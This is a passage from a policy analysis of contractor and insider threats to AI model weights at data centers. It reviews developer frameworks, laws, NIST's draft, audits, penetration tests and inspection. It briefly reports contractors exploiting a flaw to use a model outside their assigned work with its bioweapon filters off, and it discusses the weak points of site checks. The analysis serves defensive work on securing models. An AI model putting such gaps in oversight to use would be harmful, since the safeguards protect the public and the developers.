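| Server technician working for a rival company | Excluded | Covered, as corporate espionage |
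| Server technician recruited by a state that targets Anthropic | Excluded | Excluded |
| Roofer with no access to the servers, acting alone | Covered, as a basic insider | Unclear, since the roofer is not an employee and fits none of the listed groups |

Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Anthropic repeated the exclusion in a February 2026 risk report, with the same definition of a sophisticated insider. It is still unclear whether that definition covers a host's workers.

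### What replaced the 2025 commitments

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

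Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the ASL-3 protections as a minimum. For models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" and says that even malicious insiders with the highest access should not be able to use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful company paused development while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

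In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for accelerated AI research, based on the progress it expects. Under its own recommendations, it should therefore probably have security close to SL4. At that level, RAND would keep outside companies away from the protected equipment altogether. The recommendations mention contractors in connection with people who get around the company's rules on using its models, not in connection with maintenance work such as servicing pumps.

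Anthropic's February risk report lists ten notable security controls, none of which governs who enters a building. Several would still hinder a thief on site, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems and a requirement that a second employee approve access to the weights. Anthropic plans for physical attacks and withholds some details, so it may have unpublished site controls. But it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic published another risk report in August, which may have changed the scope.

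On October 19, 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of data centers to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, explaining that this area matters more as it builds its own data centers (Anthropic, 2026). It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, but it has redacted parts of the public version and says its roadmap goals are not hard commitments. Owning the site would shorten the contracting chain but would also make Anthropic responsible for thousands of construction workers.

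Anthropic has already put other work ahead of physical controls and vetting. Its *Previous goals* (2026) lists seven candidate projects from February 2026, including a pilot of continuous vetting for high-risk jobs, but the company chose two others. One was a small prototype of a highly secure research environment, which was supposed to include matching physical controls. In October, Anthropic reported that it had not focused on those controls.

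The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a recent incident involving contractors, though not at a data center. A few workers at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, and one of the company's most capable models was exposed for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip, much as the US government learned about Oakley from the French, and closed the gap on the day it confirmed the problem.

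### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

The other leading developers have published less about insiders. The frameworks below date from 2025, and the companies may have revised them since.

| Developer | Framework | Security aim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Layered security controls for models with "High" capability |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Roughly RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do |
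| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Access for a small group, with protection against hacking and theft |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Prevent theft by a motivated attacker who is not a state |

None of the four appears to settle whether a site operator's workers count as insiders. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale, which at least makes its aims comparable with others. It recommends roughly SL2, which doesn't cover insiders, for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and reserves SL3 and SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. xAI's aim covers a technician who steals weights to sell them, but not one who works for a foreign intelligence service.

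OpenAI has written the most specific description of what a guarded data center would need. In a May 2024 post on secure infrastructure, it said it expected round-the-clock monitoring, two-person rules, and a ban on carrying data-storing devices in or out, citing insider threats as the reason. OpenAI called on the industry to develop such measures but did not promise them at any site. At Abilene, it would need Oracle and Crusoe to carry them out, whereas Google, Meta and xAI own many of their data centers and can instruct their contractors more directly.

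### Laws, codes and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American laws. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. Developers who follow its security chapter are expected to state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They are also expected to limit physical access to data centers to people who need it, and to inspect the sites for unauthorized people and devices.

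The code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. This probably covers a server technician but not a roofer who leaves before the racks arrive. It is less clear whether it covers an electrician who works beside the racks. Developers may instead use other measures that achieve the same result.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its main powers over model developers are to demand documents and evaluate models, so it would learn little about who enters and leaves a building in Texas.

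California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by people inside or outside the company. This wording covers contractors whether or not they count as insiders, but the law sets no minimum level of security. A developer must describe its practices, follow them and make no misleading statements about them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company therefore runs less legal risk if it publishes only general promises than if it commits to specific measures, such as two escorts for every repair.

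SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents, but a theft of weights qualifies only if it leads to death or injury. Its whistleblower protections cover only certain employees who work on safety risks, so an electrician who saw someone open the wrong rack would have to rely on other laws.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version required developers to describe both physical and technical protections. The legislature and the governor agreed on amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

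Section 1513 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to develop cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, covering insider threats and supply chains, and to write them into its contracts. The requirements would apply to companies that develop or host AI for the department, but not to a commercial campus with no defense work.

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to a Reuters report in December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could cover all the people who enter data halls or only the companies' own employees.

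### The gap in NIST's draft

NIST's draft on AI data center security, SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson), covers only the computing environment, so it gives developers no official standard on contractors. It leaves the site, the supply chain and personnel to "a correlative initiative", for which it gives no title or date.

The draft describes insider threats as critical and names contractors among the people who could steal or sabotage a model. But because of the restriction, the remedies it proposes are mostly for computer systems, such as checking every user and device continuously and requiring human approval before a model goes into service. It also recommends confidential computing to keep data from the data center's operators, though the interposer attacks make that protection less reassuring.

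NIST has shown interest in facility construction and personnel security, listing both as topics in *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), its announcement of an online workshop in July. It is unclear whether the companion guidance had appeared by early December. The comment period on the draft ended on September 25, according to the notice for Guo and Tomlinson, but it is unclear what commenters said about contractors.

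Some of the comments probably asked for less detailed rules. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), encouraged companies to seek enough flexibility over their responsibilities in the final text. The firm noted that the draft is voluntary for private companies but that earlier NIST publications have ended up in federal contracts. If the companion guidance does too, a cloud company that wants government customers might have to apply it to its builders.

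Existing security standards fill only part of the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed widely used ones, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and NIST's SP 800-53, and found that none was designed for AI training. AI companies therefore either treat their sites as ordinary data centers or "improvise bespoke control sets". For example, the standards do not adequately protect checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model that a company saves during training to recover from failures.

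The think tank recommends adding AI-specific rules to SP 800-53 instead of writing a new standard. That would help with contractors, because SP 800-53 already has rules for supervising maintenance workers. But the analysis assumes a data center with one owner and one user. At a site with divided ownership, like Abilene, someone would have to decide which company applies each rule.

### Contract terms passed down the chain

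An AI developer's promise about subcontracted workers depends on each contract between the developer and the subcontractor passing it on. At Abilene, four agreements separate OpenAI from a typical subcontractor. If each had a 90% chance of passing on a vetting clause intact, the clause would have only a 66% chance of reaching a given subcontractor.

The contracts would show what each firm has agreed to do and whether the developer has the right to see rosters, inspect records and hear about incidents, but not whether anyone does these things. The public can't read them because companies treat such terms as confidential, as Clinton's reply to Habryka illustrates. A developer can easily check whether the terms reach subcontractors by picking ten at random and asking each for its copy of the clause and last week's roster, since a firm that has never seen the clause is unlikely to be following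 it.

### Site audits

An auditor can compare the roster with the badge records and vetting files, and watch what happens at the gate. This works well for finding widespread carelessness. If 5% of workers' files lacked a required check, a random sample of 60 files would include at least one incomplete file about 95% of the time. But if one planted worker among 5,000 had a forged file, a sample of the same size would include it only 1.2% of the time, and the auditor might not recognize the forgery.

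In a SOC 2 audit, the company chooses many of the controls that the auditor tests, and the report can leave out controls at the company's suppliers. An AI developer can therefore have a clean report that barely covers the landlord's electricians. A customer needs to ask for the landlord's own report and check whether it leaves out the guard company.

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review, but neither is a site audit. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, and Anthropic says this review will not focus on results. Outside experts may also review its risk reports, and must do so for the most capable models if the public version of the report omits important information. Anthropic selects these experts mainly for their knowledge of dangerous AI capabilities, so they may have no experience assessing a site's physical security.

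The auditors hired under the White House accord could do more if their instructions cover data centers, but they would still need permission to enter. At Abilene, an auditor working for OpenAI would depend on Oracle and Crusoe for that permission. Neither is among the six companies in the Reuters report, so neither has made a promise under the accord.

### Physical penetration tests

In a physical penetration test, a company hires people to try to get in, for example with a hard hat and a false work order. Unlike a contract or an announced audit, the test shows how guards and escorts behave when they don't know anyone is checking. It would probably have revealed that searches at Koeberg were rare.

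A few failed break-in attempts are weak evidence that a site is secure, though. If testers fail ten times in a row, their true chance of success could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. Testers also approach the site as outsiders, so they learn less about what a trusted technician could do after two years of regular visits. Testing for that insider threat requires a technician who agrees to take part in a staged violation.

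Everyone who controls the building has to authorize a physical security test. In 2019, sheriff's deputies in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two testers inside a courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county owned the building and had not been told. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. An AI developer that rents a data hall could cause the same confusion among armed guards, so its lease should specify who can approve a test and who else will know about it.

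### Government inspection

Unlike private auditors, government inspectors with the right legal authority can demand records from every firm in the contracting chain, check workers' names against intelligence files, and notice when the same subcontractor has caused problems at several companies' sites. They also don't depend on the developer for their next contract.

No US agency appears to inspect commercial AI data centers for the security of model weights. The Defense Department can inspect sites that hold classified contracts, and California's attorney general can investigate a suspected violation of SB 53. A routine inspection program would need new legislation and inspectors who understand both construction and AI hardware.

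Inspectors at an AI campus would need direct access to vetting records, which NRC inspectors lacked in Mobley's case. They would also need access to the badge system and the right to arrive unannounced. Otherwise, they would mostly see what the operator had prepared.
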